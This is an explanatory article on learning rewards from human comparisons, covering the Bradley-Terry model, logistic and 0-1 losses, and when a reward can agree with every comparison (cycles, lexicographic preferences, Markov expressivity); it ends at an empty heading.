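# When a learned reward can agree with all human comparisons, and when a preference loss has a zero-risk minimiser

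## How is a reward learned from human comparisons, and what is its expected risk?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts step by step and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that a reward function assigns to each step. This function is easy to write for a game with a score, but nobody quite knows how to write one for scrambling an egg or answering a question politely. A rough attempt often produces behaviour that scores well without doing what was intended. Reward learning from human comparisons instead fits the function to people's judgements. People look at two pieces of behaviour and say which they prefer, a program fits a reward function to their answers, and the agent then trains on the fitted function.

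*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form. Contractors compared pairs of one-to-two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, typically taking three to five seconds per judgement. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which no ready-made reward existed. Developers of large language models now use the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example answers. They then fit a reward to comparisons between responses, which is a fairly old statistical problem. Finally, they train the model to earn a high reward, with a penalty that keeps it near its starting point.

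### Trajectories, returns and labels

At each step the agent finds itself in some state, takes an action and arrives in a next state. A trajectory is a sequence of such steps. Its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ is the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the return this way. Christiano and colleagues add up the rewards without discounting, which is the case γ = 1, and note that discounting would also have been reasonable.

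A small vehicle moves on a grid. Each move costs 1, a coin is worth 1, and reaching the goal is worth 10. On the first trajectory the vehicle drives straight to the goal in two moves, so its rewards are −1 and 9. On the second it takes three moves and picks up a coin on the second move, so its rewards are −1, 0 and 9. With γ = 0.9, the first return is −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 and the second is −1 + 0 + 0.81 × 9 = 6.29. The return difference, first minus second, is 0.81. Without discounting, both trajectories have a return of 8, so the difference is 0.

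A comparison consists of such a pair, written x, and a label y, which is +1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second. For a language model, the trajectory is a single step. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the return is the reward of the response. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check for recent changes. The annotator preferred the second answer, so y = −1.

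This set-up makes two simplifications. First, it assumes that raters always prefer one clip. Christiano and colleagues also let raters call two clips equally good or impossible to compare. They recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and dropped incomparable pairs from the data. Labels of +1 and −1 cannot represent either answer. Second, it assumes that people compare trajectories by their return, though they may weigh something else. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, describe a grid task, much like the one above, in which one trajectory has the larger sum of rewards while the other shows better decisions. Someone who judges by the decisions will pick the trajectory with the lower return. Most work assumes that people go by the sum of rewards, and for single responses from a language model the distinction largely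 disappears.

### From the Bradley-Terry model to the logistic loss

People who see the same pair twice may answer differently, so a fitting method needs a model of how a reward produces partly random labels. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo first set it out in 1928, in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The model gives every item a positive strength, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). This means that odds multiply, so if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A beats C at 6 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues also show the converse, that if odds multiply in this way, the Bradley-Terry model must hold.

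In reward learning the strength of a trajectory is the exponential of its return. The probability that a person prefers the first trajectory is then

exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = G₁ − G₂.

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(G₁) gives the right-hand side. This is the sigmoid of the return difference d, an S-shaped curve that equals one half at d = 0 and approaches 0 as d falls and 1 as d rises, without reaching either. In the grid example, d = 0.81, so the model predicts that about 69% of answers will favour the direct route.

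*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula by assuming that a person sees each option's true value plus a random error and picks whichever looks larger. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley-Terry model. Normally distributed errors lead to the Thurstone-Mosteller model instead, although Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data about equally well. Christiano and colleagues modified the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

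The formula depends only on differences between returns. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a reward, because adding the same constant to the score of every response leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Adding a constant to the reward at each step, however, can change the probabilities when trajectories differ in length. In the grid example, an extra reward of 1 per step turns a clear preference into a tie, because the longer route has one more step and both returns become 9.0.

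The training loss comes from the model by maximum likelihood, that is, by looking for the reward under which the observed labels are most probable. The label +1 has probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). The label −1 has the remaining probability, which works out as 1 / (1 + exp(d)). A single expression covers both cases:

probability of the label = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), where m = y × d.

The quantity m is the margin. It is positive when the reward ranks the pair as the person did and negative when it ranks them the other way round. If the labels are independent given the pairs, the probability of a whole set of them is the product of these terms. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns a search for the largest value into a search for the smallest. Each comparison then contributes

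logistic loss = log(1 + exp(−m)).

*On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) writes the loss in this form, with labels of +1 and −1. Christiano and colleagues, and many after them, write the same function as a cross-entropy with labels of 1 and 0. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, minimising the loss is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. Liu and colleagues explain that, for a language model, engineers typically take a pretrained network, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the whole network on the comparisons.

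### The 0-1 loss, and what to do with ties

Often the only thing of interest is whether the reward puts the pair in the right order. The 0-1 loss records just that:

0-1 loss = 1 if m ≤ 0, and 0 if m > 0.

*Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) defines it this way for classifiers in general. The "≤" counts a tie as an error, which is the convention used throughout. Otherwise, a reward function that gives zero to everything would make no errors on any set of comparisons, because it ties every pair, even though it expresses no preference. Papers are not always careful about ties. Muslimani and colleagues call a pair discordant when the sign of the return difference differs from the label, and they give "margin below zero" as an equivalent condition. The two conditions differ when the return difference is exactly zero, because the sign is then 0,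 which matches neither label, but the margin is not negative.

For the two grid trajectories the losses are as follows.

| Case | Margin | Logistic loss | 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, person prefers the direct route | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0 |
| γ = 0.9, person prefers the route with the coin | −0.81 | 1.18 | 1 |
| γ = 1, either answer | 0 | 0.69 | 1 |

In the first row, the reward orders the pair correctly, so the 0-1 loss is zero, but the logistic loss is still 0.37 and would fall further if the margin grew. Engineers nevertheless train on the logistic loss because the 0-1 loss is flat except for a jump where the margin is zero. A small change to the reward therefore usually leaves the 0-1 loss unchanged, which gives a gradient method no direction to follow.

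### Sample and population

A loss belongs to one comparison. Risk is the average loss over many, and the question is which many. The empirical risk averages over the n comparisons that somebody actually collected:

empirical risk = (1/n) × (loss on comparison 1 + … + loss on comparison n).

The expected risk, E[L(m)], is the expectation of the loss L when x and y are drawn jointly from the population of comparisons, meaning the probability distribution that pairs and labels come from. The same pair can receive either label, so its expected risk weights the loss under each label by that label's probability. If 70% of people shown the grid trajectories favour the direct route, the reward with γ = 0.9 has an expected 0-1 risk of 0.30 on that pair and an expected logistic risk of 0.7 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 1.18, or about 0.61.

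Nobody can compute the expected risk from a sample alone, because it depends on the whole population, and the empirical risk can be misleading. Suppose a population consists of four equally likely pairs with fixed labels, and a reward orders three of them correctly. The reward's expected 0-1 risk is 1/4, but a sample of two independent draws misses the misordered pair with probability 9/16, and the empirical risk is then zero. Ghosh and colleagues prove their theorems for expected risk. They argue that empirical risk will behave similarly when the sample is large and the class of candidate functions is not too rich, but they offer this as a plausibility argument and leave the proof to later work.

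The population also depends on how the pairs are generated. Muslimani and colleagues assume independent draws from one fixed distribution, the standard assumption in statistics. The procedure of Christiano and colleagues did not meet this assumption because the clips came from an agent that was still learning, and the program tended to select pairs on which several provisional reward functions disagreed. An expected risk is always defined for a particular distribution of pairs and labels, so a reward that does well under one distribution may do badly under another.

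### A lowest value that no reward attains

Training looks for the reward with the smallest risk within some class, such as all the functions that a given neural network can represent. A reward that attains the smallest risk in the class is a global minimiser, but one may not exist. For example, the function exp(−c), where c can be any real number, is about 0.37 at c = 1 and about 0.00005 at c = 10, and it keeps falling as c increases. Its infimum, the greatest number less than or equal to every value of the function, is zero. But no c gives the value zero, so the function has no minimum and no minimiser. The function (c − 3)² also has infimum zero, but reaches it at c = 3.

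The same thing happens with the Bradley-Terry model in sport. If one player has won every game, the likelihood keeps rising as that player's estimated strength rises, so there is no finite best estimate. Hamilton and colleagues rule this out by requiring that, for every split of the players into two groups, someone in the second group has beaten someone in the first. The logistic loss on a single comparison has the shape of exp(−c), with the margin as c, so it shrinks towards zero but stays positive. The infimum can also be above zero. Under the 10% allowance for random answers, no predicted probability can reach 0.95, so the loss on a comparison always exceeds −log 0.95, about 0.05. The 0-1 loss, by contrast, is zero at any positive margin.

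This matters because some theorems about wrong labels require a risk of exactly zero. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, asked when a classifier trained on partly wrong labels ends up as accurate as one trained on correct labels. For the 0-1 loss, when the probability of a wrong label varies between inputs but stays below one half, their guarantee requires a minimiser whose risk on the correct labels is zero. Ghosh and colleagues extended the result to a wider family of losses in 2014, and Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, extended it to more than two classes. Both kept the zero-risk condition. Manwani and Sastry had thought it might not be very restrictive, but the 2017 paper describes it as restrictive. Muslimani and colleagues later used the 2017 theorem in reward learning to derive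 the noise tolerance of Soft-TAC, a loss they designed for comparisons. To meet the zero-risk condition, their proof starts from a reward that agrees with the correct label with probability one over the whole population. However, earlier in the paper they assume only that some reward agrees with every comparison in the finite sample, and they do not show that the population-wide reward exists.

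## What does it mean for a reward to agree with all human comparisons?

A reward can agree with every comparison that somebody collected, or with every comparison that the same procedure could produce. Muslimani and colleagues define a set of rewards for each case in the theoretical appendix of their 2026 paper. The two sets are easy to confuse, but only agreement with the whole population of possible comparisons gives an expected risk of zero.

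### The two aligned sets

The empirical aligned set contains the rewards that fit the collected data:

R_human = { r | sgn(ΔG(τₖ⁽¹⁾, τₖ⁽²⁾)) = yₖ, ∀ (τₖ⁽¹⁾, τₖ⁽²⁾, yₖ) ∈ D_h }

This is the set of all rewards r such that the sign of the return difference equals the label for every comparison in the dataset. The braces mean "the set of", the bar means "such that", ∀ means "for every" and ∈ means "in". The letter τ (tau) is a trajectory, k is the index of a comparison, and D_h is the human data. ΔG (delta G) is the return difference under r. The function sgn is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero.

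The population aligned set replaces the list of comparisons with a random draw:

R_human^pop = { r | P[ y · ΔG(τ⁽¹⁾, τ⁽²⁾) > 0 ] = 1 }

This is "the set of all rewards r such that the label times the return difference is greater than zero with probability one". The probability is over pairs and their labels drawn from the population of comparisons, which the paper writes as D_h^pop. The label times the return difference is the margin, so both definitions apply the same test to a comparison.

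If ties count as errors, the expected 0-1 risk of a reward is 1 − P[margin > 0]. A reward is therefore in the population aligned set exactly when this risk is zero, which excludes a reward that misorders even one comparison in a million.

### What "with probability one" leaves out

"With probability one", or "almost surely", is slightly weaker than "always". Suppose that a robot arm can stop at any point between 0 and 1, and that each comparison pairs a clip of the arm moving to a random point t with a clip of it at rest. The probability that t falls in an interval is the interval's length. A single point such as 0.5 has length zero, so the probability of hitting it exactly is zero, and the same is true of any finite set of points. A reward may misorder the pairs at these points and still belong to the population aligned set, because they don't affect an average over the population.

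Text is simpler because each response is a finite string of symbols, so we can number all possible pairs of responses 1, 2, 3 and so on. The pairs that each have probability zero therefore have a total probability of zero, and they are the pairs that the sampling never produces.

Which pairs those are depends on how the clips are sampled. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a small driving example with three trajectories. A safe drive has a return of 10, a car that stays parked has 0, and a crash has −50. Suppose a person prefers driving safely to parking and parking to crashing, but a faulty reward gives returns of 10, 0 and 5, which ranks the crash above the parked car. If the clips come from a driver who never crashes, the only pair that can occur is the safe drive against the parked car. The faulty reward orders this pair correctly,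 so it belongs to the population aligned set. If one comparison in a thousand sets the parked car against the crash, the faulty reward has an expected risk of 0.001 and no longer belongs to the set, even though the person's preferences are the same.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, makes this point for classifiers in general. A classifier with zero risk under one distribution may still be wrong outside that distribution's support, roughly the region where draws can fall. To have zero risk under every distribution, it must be right at every point, because if it is wrong at any point, some distribution puts all its weight there.

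### Ties and indifferent people

Both aligned sets exclude a reward that ties a pair on which the person expressed a preference. Many published definitions are looser. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses a "feasible set" of rewards that satisfy every constraint imposed by the feedback. For a plain preference, the constraint is that the less-liked trajectory's return is no greater than the other's. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies this whatever people prefer. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward's error as the probability that its margin is below zero, so the zero reward again has an error of 0.

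The zero reward is worth excluding because every behaviour is optimal under it. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) wanted a short test of whether a robot shares a person's values. They could not simply test whether a reward belongs to the set under which a given behaviour is optimal, because that set always includes the zero reward. They used strict inequalities instead and called the resulting set the aligned reward polytope.

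Another remedy is to require a minimum gap. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) looks for a reward that ranks policies, meaning rules of behaviour, in a given order, with each policy beating the next by at least a small number ε. On a finite sample of comparisons, any reward with only positive margins can meet this requirement, because multiplying it by a large enough number lifts its smallest margin above ε. In a population with infinitely many pairs, the margins may come arbitrarily close to zero, and then no multiple is large enough.

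The strict inequality suits people who always have a preference. Suppose instead that someone finds two routes equally good, has to pick one, and tosses a coin. If a reward gives the routes different returns, the margin is negative for half of the answers. If it gives them equal returns, every answer counts as an error. So the reward that ties the two routes, which describes this person best, has the worst possible 0-1 risk on the pair. If such pairs come up with positive probability, no reward belongs to the population aligned set.

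In their 2025 paper, Muslimani and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting people answer "equal". Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is a rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b, between the person's ordering and the reward's:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person order the same way, and Q is the number that they order in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties. For example, a reward might order two of three pairs as the person did and tie the third. If the person had a preference on the third pair, the coefficient is 2 / √(3 × 2), or about 0.82. If the person was indifferent too, the third pair enters none of the four counts and the coefficient is 2 / √(2 × 2) = 1, which is full agreement.

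### The shape of the set

Multiplying a reward by a positive number c multiplies every return and every margin by c, and adding two rewards step by step adds their returns and margins. So if r has a positive margin with probability one, c × r does too. If r and s both belong to the population aligned set, so does r + s, because its margin is the sum of two positive numbers except on pairs where r or s does not have a positive margin, and those pairs together have probability zero. The empirical aligned set has the same two properties, by a simpler argument.

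A set with these properties is a convex cone. It contains every positive multiple of each member and every weighted average of its members, but not the zero reward. So if one aligned reward exists, infinitely many do.

Rewards that look quite different can agree with the same comparisons. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) prove that the ordering stays the same under any change that turns every return G into αG + β, with α positive. One such change is potential-based shaping, which engineers use to speed up training. It adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where Φ is some function of the state. Over an endless trajectory the added terms cancel, apart from −Φ(starting state), so the difference in return between two trajectories with the same starting state doesn't change. The difference can change for short clips that start or end in different states.

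The cone depends on using only the direction of each preference. Lazzati and Metelli also consider feedback that gives the exact Bradley-Terry probability of a choice. If that probability is 0.7, the return difference must be log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, so doubling the reward would give the wrong probability.

#### An example with two features

This example uses the vehicle on the grid again, without discounting. Each coin is worth a, and each move is worth b, which will turn out to be negative. Every route ends at the goal, so the reward for reaching it cancels out. The difference in return between two routes is a times the difference in coins plus b times the difference in moves. A person compares three pairs of routes.

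| Comparison | Preferred route | Other route | Margin | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 coin, 3 moves | 1 coin, 5 moves | −2b | b < 0 |
| B | 2 coins, 4 moves | 0 coins, 2 moves | 2a + 2b | a > −b |
| C | 0 coins, 2 moves | 1 coin, 5 moves | −a − 3b | a < −3b |

Together, the conditions require a coin to be worth more than one move and less than three moves. With a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis, the empirical aligned set is a wedge below the horizontal axis. Its point is at the origin, and its edges pass through (1, −1) and (3, −1). The set does not include the edges or the origin.

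| Reward (a, b) | Margin on A | Margin on B | Margin on C | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| (1.5, −1) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | yes |
| (3.5, −2), the sum of the two above | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | yes |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | no, it ties B |
| (4, −1) | 2 | 6 | −1 | no |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The reward (1, −1), which the vehicle had earlier, lies exactly on an edge.

With more features, each comparison still keeps the weights on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, and the weights that satisfy every comparison form a cone with flat faces. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) uses this geometry to choose the next question, constructing a pair of trajectories that cuts the remaining region roughly in half. Only the direction of the weights matters, so the only unknown in the vehicle example is how many moves a coin is worth.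 The next question there would be, in effect, whether the person would make two extra moves for a coin.

Some comparisons rule out no rewards that the others allow. Conditions B and C already imply that b is negative, so comparison A is redundant. Brown and colleagues remove such redundant conditions from their tests. In a simulated driving task with a synthetic human, one of the tests that made no mistakes needed only six of the 100 preferences they had collected.

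#### Why a neural network spoils the picture

This applies to reward functions but not necessarily to a neural network's parameters, because the network's output is not a linear function of them. For example, suppose a network multiplies the number of coins by one parameter u and then by another parameter v. If people prefer more coins, the network is aligned when u × v > 0. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both satisfy this, and both give a reward of 1 per coin. Their average is (0, 0), which gives zero reward for any number of coins. So averaging the outputs of two aligned networks gives an aligned reward, but averaging their parameters may not. Representing the average of the outputs may also require a larger network than either of the two, so the set of rewards that a network of fixed size can represent may not be convex either.

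This is why Shi and Knox restrict themselves to rewards that are linear in chosen features. Xie and colleagues train neural networks, where each comparison cuts the parameter space along a curved surface. They use a function that counts how many comparisons each parameter setting satisfies, and they sample settings that satisfy all of them instead of describing the remaining region by its faces. Brown and colleagues point to a compromise, in which a network supplies the features and a final linear layer turns them into a reward. If the features stay fixed, the final-layer weights that satisfy every comparison again form a cone.

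### How the two sets relate

If a reward in the population aligned set is fixed before n comparisons are drawn, each draw has probability zero of being one that the reward misorders or ties. The probability that any of the n draws is such a comparison is therefore also zero, so the reward is almost surely in the empirical aligned set. Diochnos notes that, similarly, a classifier with zero risk has zero error on a random sample with probability one.

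Each reward in the population aligned set is almost surely in the empirical one, but the empirical set need not contain them all at once. In the robot arm example, suppose that people always prefer the clip in which the arm moves. For each number c between 0 and 1, let r_c be the reward that gives (t − c)² for stopping at t and nothing for staying at rest. The margin is (t − c)², which is positive unless t equals c, so every r_c is in the population aligned set. If the arm stops at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 in a sample, then r_0.2, r_0.5 and r_0.7 each tie one of the sampled pairs, so none of them is in the empirical aligned set. Any other sample excludes the rewards that match its own stopping points.

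The problem disappears when the set of possible pairs is countable, as with text. The pairs of probability zero then have total probability zero, so a random sample almost surely contains none of them, and the population aligned set lies inside the empirical one.

The empirical aligned set usually contains many rewards that misorder pairs outside the sample, and it can be non-empty even when the population aligned set is empty. For example, if 70% of people prefer one of two routes and the rest prefer the other, no reward agrees with everyone. But three people asked at random all give the same answer with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37, and then many rewards agree with the sample. So the assumption that Muslimani and colleagues (2026) make about the sample does not guarantee that the population-wide reward used in their noise-tolerance proof exists.

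### Four meanings of "consistency"

Papers on reward learning often call a reward "consistent" with human preferences, but the same word has three other meanings in the same literature.

The aligned sets express roughly what *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) calls order consistency. A learned reward is order consistent if, for any two distinct prompt-response pairs, the differences in learned reward and in true reward are both positive or both negative. This condition refers to a hidden true reward and must hold for every two pairs, not just with probability one. Taken literally, it is too strict, because even the true reward fails it when two responses are equally good. Since nobody observes the true reward, the paper then uses the probability that the learned ordering agrees with an annotation. That probability is 1 for any reward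 in the population aligned set.

"Consistent" can also describe the preferences themselves. Shi and Knox call a set of answers consistent when some choice of weights satisfies them all. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is inconsistent in this sense. No reward matches all three answers, because the first two require A to have a higher return than C and the third requires the opposite. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) rule out such cycles by assuming that human preferences are transitive.

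In statistics, a consistent estimator converges to the true value as the amount of data grows. Sun and colleagues prove a result of this kind for neural networks trained under the Bradley-Terry model. Given enough comparisons and some conditions on the network and the true reward, the learned reward approaches the true one up to an added constant. It can do so even when the population aligned set is empty. If 70% of answers favour one route, the estimated return difference converges to about 0.85, and the learned reward still contradicts 30% of the answers no matter how many are collected.

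The fourth meaning applies to losses. A surrogate is a loss, such as the logistic loss, that engineers minimise in place of the 0-1 loss. *Mind the Gap* (2026) explains that a surrogate is Bayes-consistent if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises ordering errors in the limit. Bayes-consistency guarantees nothing for a restricted class, such as networks of a given size, so the paper uses bounds specific to the class. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a related result for losses that are "classification-calibrated", a standard condition on surrogates. Under the paper's assumptions, the reward ranks responses correctly as the risk of such a loss approaches its lowest value. The lowest rate of ordering errors can still be above zero. When human answers split 70 to 30, it is 30%, and minimising a consistent loss leads to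 that rate.

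## When does a reward that agrees with every comparison exist?

The population aligned set is non-empty only if every pair of trajectories has a definite answer, the answers contain no cycles, and some real-valued score ranks the trajectories consistently with them. That score must also decompose into rewards for single steps, and the model being trained must be able to represent those rewards.

### Each pair must have one answer

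If both labels have positive probability on a set of pairs that has positive probability, the population aligned set is empty, because a reward can match only one of the two labels on a given pair. If q(x) is the probability of the less common label on pair x, every reward has an expected 0-1 risk of at least the average of q(x) over the population. For example, if people agree on 98% of pairs and split 90 to 10 on the rest, no reward has a risk below 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002.

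This excludes the Bradley-Terry model, which gives both labels positive probability on every pair. A population that follows the model exactly therefore has no aligned reward, even though its answers are assumed to come from a true reward. Muslimani and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the set on clean labels, from which the observed answers differ at some noise rate. This requires each pair to have one clean label.

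The label must also reverse when the two trajectories swap places. A rater who always picks the left-hand clip is consistent as long as each pair appears in only one order. But if the program shows A and B in both orders, the rater picks A over B in one order and B over A in the other.

### The answers must not form a cycle

That rater's choices form the shortest possible cycle. A longer cycle is A over B, B over C and C over A. If these three pairs are equally likely, every reward misorders or ties at least one of them, so the lowest possible 0-1 risk is 1/3.

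One person following a sensible rule can have cyclic preferences. Suppose someone choosing routes for the grid vehicle prefers the shorter route, unless the lengths differ by at most two moves, in which case they prefer the route with more coins. Route P takes 2 moves and collects no coins, Q takes 4 moves and collects 1, and R takes 6 moves and collects 2. Q beats P and R beats Q on coins, but P beats R because it is four moves shorter. Majority votes can also form a cycle even when no individual voter's preferences do.

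If there are finitely many trajectories and the preferences contain no cycles, a score that agrees with every comparison exists. Each trajectory's score can be the length of the longest chain of preferences leading down from it, so a trajectory preferred to nothing scores 0. Without cycles, no chain visits a trajectory twice, so with N trajectories every score is a whole number between 0 and N − 1. If A is preferred to B, putting A in front of the longest chain from B gives a chain one link longer, so A scores at least one more than B. The proof works even if many pairs are never compared.

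With infinitely many trajectories, there may be no longest chain. But if we can number the trajectories 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we can with texts, a different score works. Trajectory n gets a weight of 1/2ⁿ, and each trajectory's score is the total weight of everything below it, directly or through a chain. If A is preferred to B, everything below B is also below A. B itself is below A but not below B, because there are no cycles, so A scores higher.

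### The order must fit into the real numbers

When the options form a continuum, preferences can be free of cycles and still match no numerical score. Suppose a planner describes each route by its safety s and its speed t, both between 0 and 1. A person always chooses the safer route and picks the faster one only when two routes are equally safe. This is the lexicographic order on the unit square. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study such preferences because a critical safety requirement may have to come before everything else. They note that no real-valued score preserves this order. The classic treatment of when an ordering has a numerical score is a 1954 paper by Gerard Debreu.

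Whether this makes the population aligned set empty depends on how the pairs are drawn. If the two routes are independent uniform draws from the square, the probability that they are equally safe is zero, so the score s, which ignores speed, agrees with the person with probability one.

Now suppose that the two routes are drawn independently in only half of the pairs. In the other half, both routes have the same randomly drawn safety but independently drawn speeds, perhaps because the designers wanted to study speed on its own. No score has zero 0-1 risk on this population.

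To see why, suppose that a score u did. Draw a safety level s and two speeds at random, call the lower speed t₁ and the higher one t₂, and take the open interval from u(s, t₁) to u(s, t₂). With probability one this interval is not empty, because the faster of two equally safe routes scores higher. A second interval drawn independently in the same way does not overlap the first, with probability one, because even the slower route at the safer level scores higher than the faster route at the other level.

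Every non-empty open interval contains a rational number, and there are only countably many rationals. If each rational had probability zero of lying in a random interval, the interval would contain a rational with probability zero, which is impossible. So some rational lies in a random interval with positive probability δ, and in both of two independent intervals with probability δ². Two intervals that share a rational overlap, so overlaps have probability at least δ². This contradicts overlaps having probability zero, so u cannot exist.

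The risk can still come arbitrarily close to zero. The score n × s + t orders all equally safe pairs correctly. It misorders an independent pair only when n times the safer route's lead in safety does not make up for how much slower it is. The expected risk is 1/(6n) − 1/(24n²), which is 0.125 for n = 1, about 0.016 for n = 10 and less than 0.0002 for n = 1,000. No score attains the infimum of zero, so even the 0-1 loss can lack a global minimiser.

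Rounding removes the strict impossibility. If safety has three decimals, different levels are at least 0.001 apart, so any n above 1,000 gives zero risk. The score then needs a separate value for every combination of safety and speed, which is about a million values if speed also has three decimals. A network may not be able to output that many distinct values if its output is no more precise than each of its inputs.

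Shakerinava and colleagues instead keep the two quantities separate, building on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem about choices between lotteries. One of the usual axioms of rational choice, continuity, requires that some gamble between the best and worst of three outcomes be exactly as good as the middle one. Someone who accepts no risk of an accident, whatever the gain, violates this axiom. Hausner showed that a list of numbers compared lexicographically can represent any preferences that satisfy the other axioms. Such a list can describe the cautious route planner exactly, but a reward, as the term is used here, is a single number.

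### The score must be a sum of step rewards

Not every score for trajectories is a sum of rewards for single steps. Say a robot first fetches a screwdriver (a) or a wrench (b), and then works on a screw (c) or a bolt (d). A person prefers a-then-c to b-then-c, and b-then-d to a-then-d. There is no cycle here, and a score of 1 for the two preferred trajectories and 0 for the other two matches both answers. But if the reward for a step does not depend on earlier steps, the preferences require

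r(a) + γ r(c) > r(b) + γ r(c)

r(b) + γ r(d) > r(a) + γ r(d).

The first line gives r(a) > r(b) and the second gives r(b) > r(a). No r satisfies both, whatever the discount factor. If the two pairs are equally likely, every r has a 0-1 risk of at least 1/2.

The contradiction arises for the same reason as in a cycle. The two preferred trajectories together contain a, b, c and d once each, and so do the two rejected ones. The two pairs must therefore have equal total returns, but the comparisons require the preferred pair to have a higher total. A theorem Paul Gordan proved in 1873 implies that, for finitely many comparisons without discounting, a matching step reward exists unless some list of the comparisons, with repeats allowed, has the same steps equally often on its preferred and rejected sides.

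#### What Markov rewards can express

A Markov reward depends only on the current step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* considers three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. For each, the paper gives an environment and a task that no Markov reward expresses. In the trajectory example, an agent passes through two states and has the same two actions in each. The good trajectories use a different action in each state, and the bad ones use the same action twice. Together, the two good trajectories contain the same steps as the two bad ones, so a Markov reward cannot give both good trajectories higher returns than the bad ones.

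In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) restate the result for acceptable policies as if every finite environment contained a task that no reward can express. This is too strong, because an environment where only one action is ever available has only one policy, so any reward expresses the only possible task.

Failures also occur outside contrived cases. In small simulated environments, typically with four states and three actions, the 2021 paper drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no matching Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These shares do not carry over to human preferences, because the tasks people care about are not random. For a finite list of trajectory comparisons, a linear program can determine whether a reward fits. It maximises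 the smallest gap between the returns of preferred and rejected trajectories, and if that gap cannot exceed zero, no reward agrees with every comparison.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact condition for preferences between probability distributions over histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), there is a utility function over whole histories. A reward that may depend on the entire past then exists, because the reward at each step can be the change in utility. A Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, so an earlier step can weaken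 a preference about what follows but cannot reverse it.

Because γ(t) may vary from step to step, these rewards can fit more preferences than those with a fixed discount factor, including the two preferences about tools. Let both tools earn 0, the screw 1 and the bolt −1, and let later rewards count in full after the screwdriver and not at all after the wrench. Then a-then-c has a return of 1, b-then-c and b-then-d have 0, and a-then-d has −1, which matches both preferences. No such reward works if the person also prefers a-then-c to a-then-d and b-then-d to b-then-c, because the choice of tool then reverses the preference between screw and bolt, which no γ(t) allows. For the same reason, no such reward fits the example with two states and two actions.

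Adding more information to the state solves the problem. If the state records which tool the robot is holding, turning a screw with a screwdriver and turning it with a wrench are different steps and can earn different rewards. If the state contains the whole history, any score for trajectories can be written as a sum of step rewards. This is usually the case for language models, because a response counts as a single step and the prompt contains the conversation so far. A serious drawback for long trajectories in general is that the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

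#### Do people add up rewards?

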